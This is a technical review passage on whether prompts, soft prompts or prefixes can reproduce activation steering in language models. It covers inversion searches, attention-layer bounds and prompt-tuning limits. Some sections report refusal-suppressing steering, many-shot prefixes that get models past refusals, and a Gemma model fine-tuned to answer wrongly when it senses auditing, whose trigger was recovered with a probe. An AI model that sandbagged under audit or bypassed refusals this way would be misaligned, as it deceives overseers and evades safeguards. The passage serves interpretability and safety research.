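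The count changes greatly if a prompt has to match the steered activations at every position. If the prompt is the same length as the steered text, each token supplies only about 17 bits once the earlier tokens are fixed, while the activation it has to match has 32,768. The first position is even harder to match in a model with a start marker. Every prompt begins with that marker, and later tokens can't affect its activation, so that activation is always the same. If steering shifts it along with the others, no prompt of equal length can match the sequence.

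One could also put thousands of extra tokens at the front of the prompt and try to match the steered activations at later positions. These tokens supply many more bits, but those bits have to determine the activations at all the later positions. A full context window holds 2.2 million bits, enough to specify 67 arbitrary 16-bit activations in a row. For 68 or more, there are fewer prompts than possible sequences of activations, so most such sequences have no matching prompt. But steered sequences are a small and far from random subset of these, so the count doesn't show whether any particular steered sequence has a match.

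## Searches for prompts that reproduce steered activations

The theorems rule out exact matches but do not show how close a prompt can come to a steered activation. Trying every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. Researchers have instead searched for text that produces a given activation, or measured how far a working prompt's activations are from steered ones.

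### Reading a prompt back from its activations

SipIt, the inversion algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from the activations that a model computed for it. It needs the activation at every position in one layer. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so the first activation depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces the first recorded activation. It keeps that token, tries candidates after it to match the second activation, and repeats this until it has recovered the whole prompt.

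Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, and the hidden prompt is "B A". SipIt tries A, B and C on their own, and only B matches the activation at position 1. It then tries "B A", "B B" and "B C", and "B A" matches the activation at position 2. For a ten-token prompt and Llama 3.2 1B's vocabulary, this takes at most 1.3 million trials, whereas trying every possible prompt would take 10⁵¹.

In practice, SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts, some of which were random strings, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt.

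### The same search on steered activations

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on steered activations from the chat versions of three small models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They used two steering vectors. Subtracting the first suppresses refusals, and they tested it on ten harmful requests. Adding the second produces the "evil" persona, and they tested it on ten open questions about subjects such as careers and justice.

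SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. Running candidates in batches causes small numerical differences, so Mishra and colleagues counted a match when one token's distance was about a tenth of the next-closest token's. On steered activations, SipIt failed at the first token for every model and every prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced an activation close to the steered one. A version of the Llama model with weights rounded to 4 bits showed the same pattern.

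This failure was almost inevitable. At position 1, the Llama model can produce at most one activation per vocabulary token, and only one in total if every prompt opens with the same start marker. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, so it never tries adding text in front, which might produce a match at a later position. The result is consistent with the theorem but adds little to it.

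Mishra and colleagues then continued the search by taking the nearest token at each position, even though it didn't match. In most cases these tokens formed the original prompt, with an occasional error such as a wrong formatting token at the end. When the model received this reconstructed prompt without steering, it gave its ordinary reply. Raising the steering strength didn't bring other tokens closer. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that steering shifts activations in ways that no other prompt can reproduce.

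There is a simpler geometric explanation. At the steering layer, the steered activation is the original one plus λv, so the distance between them is the length of λv. The robustness theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a short enough vector leaves the original token nearest. Even a much longer one may not change the nearest token, because only the part of it that points toward a rival token matters. If the original token's activation is (0, 0), a rival's is (2, 0) and steering adds (0, 5), the steered activation is 5 from the original and about 5.4 from the rival, and the original would still be nearest if steering added (0, 500).

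A difference of means probably behaves like this, because averaging over many texts removes much of what distinguishes one token from another. So the experiment is good evidence that swapping a single token doesn't imitate the steering vector. But SipIt changes only one token at a time, and a prompt that differs in many places could still come closer.

### Putting examples in front

Mishra and colleagues tested longer prompts with the refusal vector by putting 1 to 64 worked examples before each test request. Each example consisted of another harmful request and the steered model's reply to it. They ran the unsteered model on the examples, the test request and the steered model's reply to that request. They then compared the activations at the test request and its reply with those from a steered run on the same request and reply without the examples.

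With no examples, the distance is again the length of λv, so a prefix has brought the model closer to the steered state only if the distance falls below that length. In the Llama model, the distance rose as the number of examples grew, even though with 32 or 64 examples the model began to answer requests that it would normally refuse. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance rose only slightly, but again no prefix came close to a match. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples get past refusals through a different internal mechanism from steering.

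The change in behavior is less clear than it sounds, because a reply counted as a success if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. In one sample with 64 examples, the model didn't refuse, but it misread the request and answered a harmless one.

The rising distance is also hard to interpret, because straight-line distance includes changes that may have nothing to do with refusal. Sixty-four examples also change the topic, the format and the length of the text. If d is the change that a prefix makes to an activation, then

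‖d − λv‖² = ‖λv‖² − 2 d·(λv) + ‖d‖²

The middle term rewards movement in the steering direction, while the last term penalizes movement in any direction. Suppose steering would move an activation from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and a prefix moves it to (3, 4). The prefix moves the activation as far along v as steering would, but leaves it 4 units from the target, farther than the 3 units with no prefix. Distinguishing this prefix from one that never moves the activation along v requires measuring the movement along v separately.

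In shorter, preliminary attempts, Mishra and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that improves a prompt by repeatedly rewriting it, to search for prompts that would make the unsteered model give the steered reply. The resulting prompts typically quoted part of the reply and included an instruction to continue in the same way. In the sample the researchers show, the model still refused, and its activations didn't match the steered ones.

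In another trial, they put the entire steered reply in the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those words still differed from the steered ones. So a prompt can reproduce a steered output without reproducing the activations that produced it, although copying is a special case because the prompt already contains the answer.

Finally, they trained between 1 and 15 soft tokens for a single request. The soft tokens failed to reproduce the steered reply, and when they replaced these with the nearest real tokens, the model refused as usual. The theorem doesn't cover soft tokens, so their failure to reproduce the reply may only mean that training didn't find a solution.

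### Aiming the search at the activations

Mishra and colleagues chose all these longer prompts to change the model's behavior, and compared activations only afterwards. Akar made the activations themselves the target. Chat software inserts a fixed series of formatting tokens between the user's text and the model's reply. Akar added the "answer in German" vector at these positions, in four layers, and recorded the resulting activations t. The task was then to find a suffix s for the user's text that minimizes

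L(s) = Σ ‖a(s) − t‖²

where a(s) is the unsteered activation with the suffix in place and the sum runs over the formatting positions and the four layers. Since the formatting tokens are the same for every prompt, a suffix of any length can be compared with the target.

The search starts with a suffix of 20 filler tokens, all x's. In each of 250 rounds, the program uses gradients to list 256 promising replacements for each token. It then tries 512 versions of the suffix, each with one token replaced, and keeps the version with the smallest L.

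Akar ran the search separately for each of 30 English prompts, with the vector at strength 2. The suffixes made Gemma-2-2B answer in German 87% of the time, and three other models of up to 4 billion parameters at least 97% of the time. Steering Gemma directly at the same positions made it answer in German 90% of the time, so the suffixes worked almost as well. When the same search targeted a fixed German opening sentence instead of activations, Gemma answered in German only 37% of the time.

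The suffixes still didn't reach the target activations. In a run that fitted one suffix to 20 prompts at once, the distance fell quickly at first but hardly changed after about 100 rounds. Soft tokens trained on the same target came closer than any suffix made of real tokens. On Gemma at strength 1, they also produced German 97% of the time, compared with 53% for the suffixes. But when Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest real one, the model never answered in German. The suffixes may have stayed farther from the target because no text gets as close as the soft tokens do, or because a search that changes one token at a time gets stuck, and Akar's experiments don't show which.

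A smaller distance also didn't reliably mean a better imitation. In one variant, Akar had a larger model rewrite a half-finished suffix as readable text before the search continued. This raised Gemma's rate of German answers on new prompts from 73% to 97%, but the final distance was about the same. For a vector that suppresses refusals, the search reduced the distance about as much as it did for the German vector, but the suffixes reproduced the behavior much less fully. So no single tolerance ε would work for both vectors.

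Akar also derived a new steering vector from the suffixes, by subtracting the activations without a suffix from those with it and averaging the differences over the 30 prompts. At strength 2, this vector made Gemma answer in German 80% of the time. So although the suffixes did not reproduce the target activations, they had moved the activations in a direction that can make Gemma answer in German.

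These results cover only a few positions just before the reply. Ordinary steering also changes the activations at the user's words, which a suffix can't affect because it comes after them. A prefix can affect them, so Akar tried prefixes with a target that included those words. These prefixes made Gemma answer in German at most 33% of the time, compared with 67% for the best prefix aimed at the formatting tokens alone. German is also an easy test, because a user can just ask for a reply in German.

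### How near is near?

A prompt can get closer to a steered state when it has to match less of it. Matching a single number is much easier than matching thousands of numbers at several positions, as Akar's suffixes had to do. Those suffixes came close enough to change the language of the reply.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, searched for text that strongly activates one chosen feature inside a model. They used 205 features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many components that ideally each stand for one concept. Their basic method resembles Akar's search but penalizes unnatural text. For 95% of the features, it found text that activated the feature more strongly than the strongest examples from a large text corpus. A prompt can therefore produce an activation that goes beyond anything seen in ordinary text and is in that respect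 off-manifold.

Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Gemma to give wrong answers whenever the text suggested that someone was auditing it. When they searched for text that made wrong answers more likely, they never recovered this trigger. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect the trigger, and searched for text that moved the activations in the probe's direction. This text produced wrong answers nearly every time. As with Akar's German suffixes, targeting activations worked better than targeting outputs, although here the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probe.

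For the full activation, a sensible tolerance might be the distance between two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using instructions that make the model flatter the user. They recorded how such an instruction changes the activations at each token of the reply, and how steering changes them at the same tokens. Their measure is

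‖change from prompt − change from steering‖ / ‖change from prompt‖

A value of 0 means the two sets of activations are the same, and 1 means steering comes no closer to the prompt's activations than not steering does.

When Heyman and Vandeputte steered at layer 16 only, the value rose above 1 at that layer, so the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. In later layers it fell below 1. They suggest that the later layers partly undo the unfamiliar change. If so, distances measured at the steering layer, like those of Mishra and colleagues, may exaggerate the difference that remains by the time the model picks a token. Part of the mismatch arises because ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, while an instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

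Heyman and Vandeputte also trained steering vectors for every layer to copy the effect of an instruction, with each vector's strength at a token depending on the activation there. From layer 10 onward, the steered activations were closer to those from the original instruction than activations from paraphrases were. These steered states are therefore close to states that a prompt can reach.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why such copying can work. It considers a single attention step in which a vector added to one token produces the same output as a whole prompt, at least for certain queries. For any other query, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from those queries, and it can't exceed the spread of the values that attention averages.

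But Heyman and Vandeputte trained their vectors to stay close to a prompt, and ordinary difference-of-means vectors don't have that constraint. None of these studies both searches for the closest prompt to a state steered at every position and compares the remaining distance with the distance between paraphrases. Both steps are needed to find out how close prompts can come to ordinary steering.

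## How far added tokens can move an attention layer

When a search fails to find a prompt that matches a steered activation, a better search might still succeed. Ruling out every prompt requires proving a limit on how far added tokens can move the activations. That limit has to come from attention, because attention is the only way a prompt can affect the text after it.

### The output is a weighted average

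Suppose that in the earlier phrase "Morning or after", one attention head in the first layer, at the position of "after", gives the three tokens exponentiated scores of 1, 1 and 8. These add up to 10, so the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If we add the token "work" in front, with an exponentiated score of 10, the total becomes 20, so "work" gets a weight of 0.5 and the three old weights halve. The new output is half the old output plus half the value of "work".

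The same arithmetic works for any number of added tokens. If g is the sum of the text tokens' exponentiated scores and S is the sum for the prompt tokens, then

new output = (1 − w) · old output + w · average prompt value, with w = S / (g + S)

The average weights each prompt token's value by its exponentiated score. If the old output is (2, 0) and the value of "work" is (0, 4), then w = 0.5 gives (1, 2). An exponentiated score of 90 would raise w to 0.9 and move the output to (0.2, 3.6). This token can only move the output along the line from (2, 0) to (0, 4), and the output never reaches (0, 4) because the original text always keeps some weight.

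With more tokens, the output stays inside the convex hull of all the values, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them. For three values it is usually a triangle. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a token has the same value wherever it appears, so each head has at most 128,256 possible values. No prompt of any length can take the head's output outside their hull. (A tuned prefix obeys the same averaging rule, but its trained values can lie outside this hull.)

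The attention weights on the text also keep their proportions. In the example, "after" still gets eight times the weight of "Morning" once "work" is there. So a prompt can reduce the influence of the whole text on a first-layer head, but it can't change which word of the text gets the most weight. This assumes that the scores between text tokens stay the same when a prompt moves them to later positions, which is true of rotary position embeddings because only the distance between two tokens matters.

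From the second layer on, a prompt can do much more. It has already changed the activations at the text positions, so the text's queries, keys and values change too. The output is still a weighted average, but the "old output" in the formula is no longer what the head would have produced without the prompt.

### The self-attention control theorem

Bhargava and colleagues used this split between prompt and text to prove that some outputs of an attention layer are unreachable. They fix a text and a target, which specifies one output vector for each text position, and ask whether k prompt tokens can produce it. Let y be the layer's output at some text position when there is no prompt, and let y⊥ be the part of y at right angles to the target there. The target is unreachable if, at any text position,

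‖y⊥‖ > kγ, where γ = e^α σᵥ Mᵤ / g and α = σ_q σ_k Mᵤ Mₓ / √d

The symbols are:

- g: the sum of the exponentiated scores of the text tokens at this position, as before
- Mᵤ and Mₓ: the greatest length of any prompt vector and of any text vector that enters the layer
- σ_q, σ_k and σᵥ: the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices, meaning the most by which each matrix can lengthen a vector
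- d: the number of coordinates in a query or key
- α: the highest score that a prompt token could get under these limits

The proof compares the contributions of the prompt and the text. A query from the text has length at most σ_q Mₓ, and a prompt token's key has length at most σ_k Mᵤ. Their dot product can't exceed the product of these lengths, so after division by √d the score is at most α. The exponentiated scores of the k prompt tokens therefore sum to at most ke^α. Each prompt token's value vector has length at most σᵥMᵤ, so before the softmax divides by the total, the prompt contributes a vector of length at most ke^α σᵥMᵤ.

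Before the same division, the text contributes gy. To hit the target exactly, the prompt must cancel the part of gy perpendicular to the target, which has length g‖y⊥‖. It can't do so if g‖y⊥‖ > ke^α σᵥMᵤ. Both contributions have the same denominator, so it doesn't affect this comparison, and dividing the inequality by g gives the theorem.

The theorem excludes whole regions, because if a target fails the test by some margin, targets close to it fail too. This is a stronger kind of result than the one by Mishra and colleagues, whose proof doesn't rule out prompts coming arbitrarily close to a steered activation. The theorem also covers soft prompts whose vectors are no longer than Mᵤ, because the proof doesn't assume that the vectors come from a vocabulary.

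### A case with four text tokens

Suppose the text has four tokens, each with a score of 0 and so an exponentiated score of 1. Then g = 4. Let α = 1, and let no value be longer than 1, so that σᵥMᵤ = 1. This gives γ = e/4, or about 0.68.

Suppose also that the output without a prompt is (1, 0) and the target is (0, 0.5). The two are at right angles, so ‖y⊥‖ = 1. With one prompt token the limit is 0.68, so the theorem rules the target out. With two tokens the limit is 1.36. The output without a prompt is an average of value vectors of length at most 1, so ‖y⊥‖ can't exceed 1 for any target. The theorem therefore rules out no targets when the prompt has two or more tokens.

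But two tokens still can't reach (0, 0.5). By the averaging formula, their weight w is at most 2e/(4 + 2e), or 0.58. Their values need a negative first coordinate to bring the output's first coordinate to zero, which leaves at most 0.39 for the second. Reaching 0.5 takes at least three tokens. The theorem doesn't rule out two because it uses only the target's direction and ignores its length. It also never rules out (−0.5, 0), because (1, 0) has no component at right angles to that target, but by the averaging formula, reaching it takes at least five tokens.

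### Why the theorem says little about real models

The factor e^α makes the limit very loose. If prompt and text vectors have the same maximum length, the theorem can exclude a target only when ke^α is less than g. For α = 10, e^α is about 22,000. If the text tokens' scores are near 0, then even with a one-token prompt, the text would need more than about 22,000 tokens before the theorem could exclude any target. The value α is also a worst case, because it combines the longest vectors with the most that the matrices can stretch any vector. The vocabulary may contain no token that scores close to it.

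The theorem also covers a single attention layer without the residual connection or the feed-forward part. In the first layer, the residual connection is easy to add because it contributes the text token's own embedding, which the prompt doesn't change. One can subtract that embedding from the target and apply the theorem to the rest. The feed-forward part is harder to add because it can stretch a small difference or shrink a large one. The argument fails in later layers because y and g depend on the prompt there. Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to full transformer blocks as an open problem.

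### When a text drowns out other tokens

The weight w = S/(g + S) can also be tiny. If a text has a very large g, anything else in the context has little influence on the output. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, wrote a program that can prove this for a particular trained model. They call a model "overwhelmed" by a fixed string s if its next token after

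s + t + q

is the same for every string t up to a given length. The final token q is also fixed, because the model makes its prediction at that position and the choice of q matters a great deal.

Even if t is only ten tokens long, it has far too many possible versions to try them all, so the program computes limits. For each position in t, it finds the lowest and highest score that any token there could get, which gives the largest possible weight of t as a whole. From this it works out how far t can move the attention output, and then how much the rest of the model could amplify that movement. Swapping one t for another can't change any token's final score by more than the resulting number, W.

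The program then runs the model on one arbitrary t and measures the gap between the two highest scores. If W is less than half the gap, s overwhelms the model. Suppose "noon" leads by 3 and W is 1.4. Another t could at most lower the score of "noon" by 1.4 and raise its rival's by 1.4, which would leave "noon" ahead by 0.2. If W were 1.6, the program would return "Inconclusive", since W is only an upper limit and the real change may be smaller.

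Stambler and colleagues describe W as a worst-case bound on over-squashing. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, where it means squeezing information from many sources into one vector until the differences between them nearly vanish. *Transformers need glasses!* proved that this happens in the limit of very long sequences, whereas the program gives a guarantee for a specific text and set of weights.

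They tested it on a one-layer model they had trained on news articles, with activations of 512 numbers. The fixed strings had up to 500 tokens and consisted of random characters, news sentences or the repeated phrase "what is it". The final token was a question mark. They limited t to reorderings of the tokens in a line from *Hamlet* or a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*. This is a much weaker test than allowing any t, though the 24 words from *Hamlet* alone have more than 10²¹ different orders.

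The limit W hardly changed until the context reached about 180 tokens, then dropped sharply there and again at around 350. For some combinations, the program proved that the order of the words in t made no difference to the next token. This proof still held as the model generated more tokens with the *Hamlet* line and a repeated or random fixed string, but it stopped holding after a few tokens with the news sentences and the longer passage.

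Reordering is easier to handle partly because of how Stambler and colleagues define the rescaling step before attention. Their formulas use means and variances taken across the whole context, whereas transformers normally rescale each position separately. In their model, a new token in t therefore changes even the vectors of the fixed tokens, while a reordering does not change them. A more conventional model might give tighter limits for arbitrary t. But the main obstacle is depth. Stambler and colleagues say that their limits for models with several layers are too loose to be useful.

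### Limits for deep models

Other researchers have proved limits for transformers of any depth but have not computed them for a particular model. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, compare two inputs of the same length that end in the same token. They prove that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if the inputs differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, each next-token probability differs by at most ε. The value of δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the input. The theorem covers rotary position embeddings and the usual kind of layer normalization.

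If two prompts of k tokens precede the same m tokens of text, the two inputs differ in at most k/(k + m) of their positions. So if k stays fixed while the text grows, the choice of prompt eventually makes almost no difference. Pasten and colleagues also show that if a model keeps predicting a sequence correctly by a fixed margin, however long the sequence gets, then after a long enough stretch of it the model will continue the sequence whichever prompt of fixed length came first.

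The difficulty in the proof is that attention near the start of the input averages over only a few tokens. Changing the first token may greatly alter the activations at the next few positions, and later layers pass those changes on. The proof shows that the strongly altered positions remain a small share of all positions after every layer.

To test whether this matters at realistic lengths, Pasten and colleagues gave several language models a string of 190 zeros and then changed some of the digits at random. Changing one digit never changed a model's predicted next token. But zero is also the sensible guess after 189 zeros and a single 1, so this result is weak evidence about the limits of attention. Changes had the most effect near the end of the string and almost none near the start.

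The second test used 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with a one-token syntax error. The models had to answer whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, and phi-4 gave the same answer every time. Llama's changed answers show that one token in a fairly long input can still decide the answer. The failures don't show that attention was the cause, because a model may also miss an error if it is bad at checking Python.

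Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, worked out how fast the influence fades. In a transformer with L layers and an input of n tokens, replacing K tokens other than the last changes the final scores by at most

K · C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C is a constant that depends on the model. The division by n comes from averaging: if the scores have an upper and a lower limit, no token's weight can stay large as the number of competitors grows. The logarithms arise because a change can also travel through other positions. Suppose every position attends equally to all the positions up to its own, and the first token's value changes by 1. After one layer, position j has changed by 1/j. At position 1,000, that is 0.001. A second layer averages these changes over all positions, and 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.5, so position 1,000 changes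 by 0.0075. Each further layer can add another factor of about ln n.

For Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, these factors far outweigh the division by n. At the model's full context of 131,072 tokens, the limit for a single replaced token is about 90 billion times C, and it wouldn't fall below C until the input had roughly 10²⁷ tokens. C is probably large too, because in the proof it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the highest attention score, much like e^α in the self-attention control theorem.

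Qiao and colleagues also construct transformers in which the influence fades this slowly, so no proof about transformers in general can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor. A useful limit would have to use the weights or attention patterns of a particular model. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) gives a bound that uses each layer's attention pattern, but it only limits how strongly one activation responds to a small change in another. It doesn't cover replacing a token, which is a larger change.

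Pasten's and Qiao's results also depend on the attention scores staying within fixed limits as the input grows. Some models multiply the scores by the logarithm of the input's length, which lets attention stay focused on a few tokens. When Pasten and colleagues made this change, the models became much more sensitive to altered digits. They also point out that their theorem covers only a fixed number of reasoning steps, so it doesn't apply to a model that writes more intermediate text as the input gets longer.

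As one step in a proof, Qiao and colleagues show that a given transformer has a number M such that no input of any length produces an activation longer than M. Any two activations that prompts produce are therefore at most 2M apart. If steering adds a vector of length 2M + ε, the steered activation is at least ε away from everything a prompt can produce. So when steering is strong enough, no prompt can match the steered activation even approximately. But nobody has computed M for a model in use, and steering may make the output incoherent long before the added vector reaches that length.

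## What soft prompts and tuned prefixes can do compared with fine-tuning

Soft prompts and tuned prefixes don't have to use words from the vocabulary, but like written prompts they affect the text only through attention. Comparing them with fine-tuning therefore isolates the effect of that limit. Every written prompt has an equivalent prefix, so if no prefix of a given length can do something, no written prompt of that length can either. But a trained prefix may perform well on a task that no written prompt can do.

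### What each extra freedom is worth

Li and Liang supported their ranking of text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes with an experiment on GPT-2 Medium. The model had to turn data about a restaurant, such as its food, price and location, into a sentence. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures the overlap with sentences that people wrote for the same data. Fine-tuning all the weights scored 68.2, and a tuned prefix scored 69.7. A soft prompt scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty. Li and Liang concluded that input vectors alone aren't expressive enough. A text prompt has to pick its vectors from the embedding table, so they treated the soft prompt's score as an upper limit for text prompts.

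That limit applies only to text prompts of the same length, and only if training found the best soft prompt. A test score depends on how well a method learns from its examples as well as on what it can express. Prefixes longer than ten vectors fitted the restaurant training data better than shorter ones but did slightly worse on new data. With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefixes beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU points on average. On a larger task, summarizing news articles, fine-tuning led by about one point on a similar overlap score, even when the prefix had 2% as many parameters as the model.

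### Why a prefix can't reorder a layer's attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix can change in one attention layer. If text position i gives a share aᵢ of its attention to a one-vector prefix, the averaging formula from the previous section changes the head's output from tᵢ to

t′ᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ + aᵢ μ

where μ is the prefix's value vector. As with a written prompt in the first layer, the attention among the text's own tokens keeps its proportions. The text determines how far the output moves towards μ, but it has no effect on μ itself. A prefix of n vectors could pull the output in up to n directions. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the attention was split among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every text, so the pull hardly changed direction.

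To test the consequences, they trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, and it got 91% of test sequences right. To write the first digit of its answer, the head attends most to the smallest digits in the input, but sorting in descending order requires attending to the largest. Fine-tuning the model on descending examples raised its accuracy on the new task to 85%, while tuning a one-vector prefix on the same examples left it at 0%.

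A prefix can't make the head favor the largest digits instead. The task might still be possible, because even a small share of attention leaves a trace of those digits in the head's output, and the feed-forward part might use it. But training produced no prefix that worked this way.

In a deeper model, a prefix can change the attention of the next layer. Petrov and colleagues show this for two attention layers with nothing in between. The second layer's score for positions i and j is

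t′ᵢᵀ H t′ⱼ

where the matrix H combines the layer's query and key weights. Both vectors now contain some of μ, which can change the ranking. Let H be the identity matrix, so that the score is a plain dot product. If the query position has the output (1, 0) and two other positions have (1, 0) and (0.8, 1), their scores are 1 and 0.8. Now let a first-layer prefix with μ = (0, 1) take half the attention everywhere. The query position becomes (0.5, 0.5), the other two become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 1), and their scores are 0.5 and 0.7. The second layer now prefers the other token. Fine-tuning could also change H, which a prefix leaves as it is.

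To see how much depth helps, Petrov and colleagues trained models on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two. A tuned prefix scored 93% on a task that combined two of these, sorting the digits and adding one to each. But prefixes failed when the model had to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3 1 3 becomes 2 1 2. In a four-layer model, a prefix of 12 vectors scored 0% on this task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix, scored 92% with the same number of trainable parameters.

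The LoRA update changed only the feed-forward parts, so the prefix's failure can't be explained simply by its leaving the query and key matrices unchanged. Petrov and colleagues point out that a prefix vector interacts with each text token only through a single number, its attention score. But their LoRA update had rank one, so it also adds a fixed direction scaled by one number that depends on the activation, and the single score doesn't fully explain the difference. LoRA's number can be negative or very large, while a prefix's share of attention lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the share left for the text.

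### Two examples that share a token

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that a single transformer layer can't always fit two training examples with the same soft prompt, however long the prompt is. In their counterexample, both inputs end in the same token, but the layer has to produce a different output vector at that token for each input.

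A two-coordinate example shows the conflict. Suppose the head's output at the shared token is (1, 0) in one example and (−1, 0) in the other, and the targets are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The token's query and the prompt are the same in both examples, so the prompt's average value p is too. The prompt moves each output part of the way towards p. For the first output to reach its target, p must lie to the right of (2, 0), and for the second, it must lie to the left of (−2, 0). p can't do both, and at least one output always misses its target by 1 or more.

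The full construction must also account for the feed-forward part, which may map several attention outputs to the same final vector. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues therefore use activations with enough coordinates to make every candidate target conflict. Four coordinates are enough if the feed-forward weights are small.

Fine-tuning can fit both examples because the two attention outputs differ, and the feed-forward part can learn to map each one to its own target. In an experiment with ten-dimensional activations, making trained soft prompts longer stopped reducing the error beyond a certain length. Fine-tuning the feed-forward part or applying a small LoRA update brought the error almost to zero.

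A single steering vector couldn't fit these examples either, because it shifts every output by the same amount, and here one output has to move right and the other left. A tuned prefix can come close to such a shift within one layer. If the prefix's value is (0, 1000) and it gets a thousandth of the attention everywhere, (1, 0) becomes (0.999, 1) and (−1, 0) becomes (−0.999, 1), which is nearly a shift by (0, 1). A written prompt can't do the same for an arbitrary direction, because the values of its tokens are fixed.

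Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also compared how many trainable numbers each method needs. For some sets of n examples, a one-layer model with d coordinates (where n is smaller than d) needs at least n soft-prompt vectors, or nd numbers. LoRA needs at most a constant times nd. These bounds grow at the same rate, so they don't show that soft prompts need more trainable numbers than LoRA.

Their result for deeper models is also less restrictive than it may seem. It assumes that every attention and feed-forward block shrinks the differences between its inputs. Adding the block's output to the residual stream then can't cancel those differences, so two different inputs never produce the same output vector. But a task rarely requires identical vectors, because many different activations can make the same token, such as "yes", most probable. The assumption also limits the size of the prompt vectors,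 but when Wang, Chauhan and colleagues trained a soft prompt on LLaMA-7B, its vectors kept growing until the training error levelled off.

### How much a soft prompt can store

These results concern tasks chosen to be difficult. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved a more general limit in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*. The number of input-output pairs a soft prompt can make a transformer reproduce grows at most linearly with the prompt's length, whatever the transformer's weights. Putting worked examples in a prompt also takes space proportional to the number of examples. Meyer and colleagues conclude that this method already scales optimally with length, so training the soft prompt's vectors can bring at most a linear gain.

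They also proved that there is a limit a longer prompt can't remove. For a given model and maximum size of input vectors, the limit sets in at some number K of pairs. Beyond K, the share of possible sets of outputs that prompts can produce falls exponentially as the number of pairs grows.

The proof treats a very long prompt as a distribution of vectors instead of a list, which is possible because attention averages over tokens. As long as the vectors stay within a certain size, a layer can amplify a small change in this distribution only up to a limit, which doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Prompts with nearly the same distribution therefore have nearly the same effect, and only a finite number of distributions differ noticeably from one another.

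This limit on amplification grows exponentially with the size of the attention weights times the squared length of the vectors. If that product is 10, the limit allows one layer to amplify a change by about 15 billion times the size of its value matrix. K may therefore be far larger than the number of pairs that fit in any real context window. A more informative result from Meyer and colleagues is that, for any two inputs to a single layer, the pairs of outputs that soft prompts can reach almost form a hyperplane, a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the whole space. So conflicts like the one between Wang, Chauhan and colleagues' two examples are typical in a single layer.

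### Transformers built for soft prompts

Other theorems seem to contradict this, because they show that a soft prompt can make a frozen transformer do almost anything. The simplest is by Petrov, Torr and Bibi themselves. With a vocabulary of A, B and C, there are 27 ways to assign a reply token to each possible input token. One written prompt token can select at most three of them, but Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of the 27. Let 1/3, 2/3 and 1 stand for A, B and C. To make the model answer A with B, B with C and C with A, the user sets the vector to (2/3, 1, 1/3). The model looks up the coordinate for the input token and outputs the token that its value stands for.

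Trained models can also use some of this extra capacity. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single soft vector instead, they found at least 46,812 different ten-token completions in a non-exhaustive search.

A universal approximation theorem for prompting extends this to continuous functions. It states that for every function in some broad class, there is a soft prompt that makes the model compute that function to within a chosen error. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues include such a theorem in their paper, alongside their results on the limits of prompting. They fix the error and the maximum slope of the functions, and round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. With four possible inputs and four possible outputs, for example, there are 4⁴ = 256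 functions. They then build a transformer whose weights encode all of these functions, and the prompt selects which one the transformer computes.

Later theorems hold for smaller transformers. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) needs only one attention head and a number of layers proportional to the input's length, according to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025). *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortens the prompt by giving the first layer an unusual non-linear function designed for approximation.

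Hu and colleagues (2025) also limit the size of the transformer, but their construction can require an impractically long prompt. Meyer and colleagues calculated the prompt length needed to reproduce just two input-output pairs of size 2. Even with an allowed error about as large as the longest embedding vectors in BERT, an older language model, the length would exceed 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

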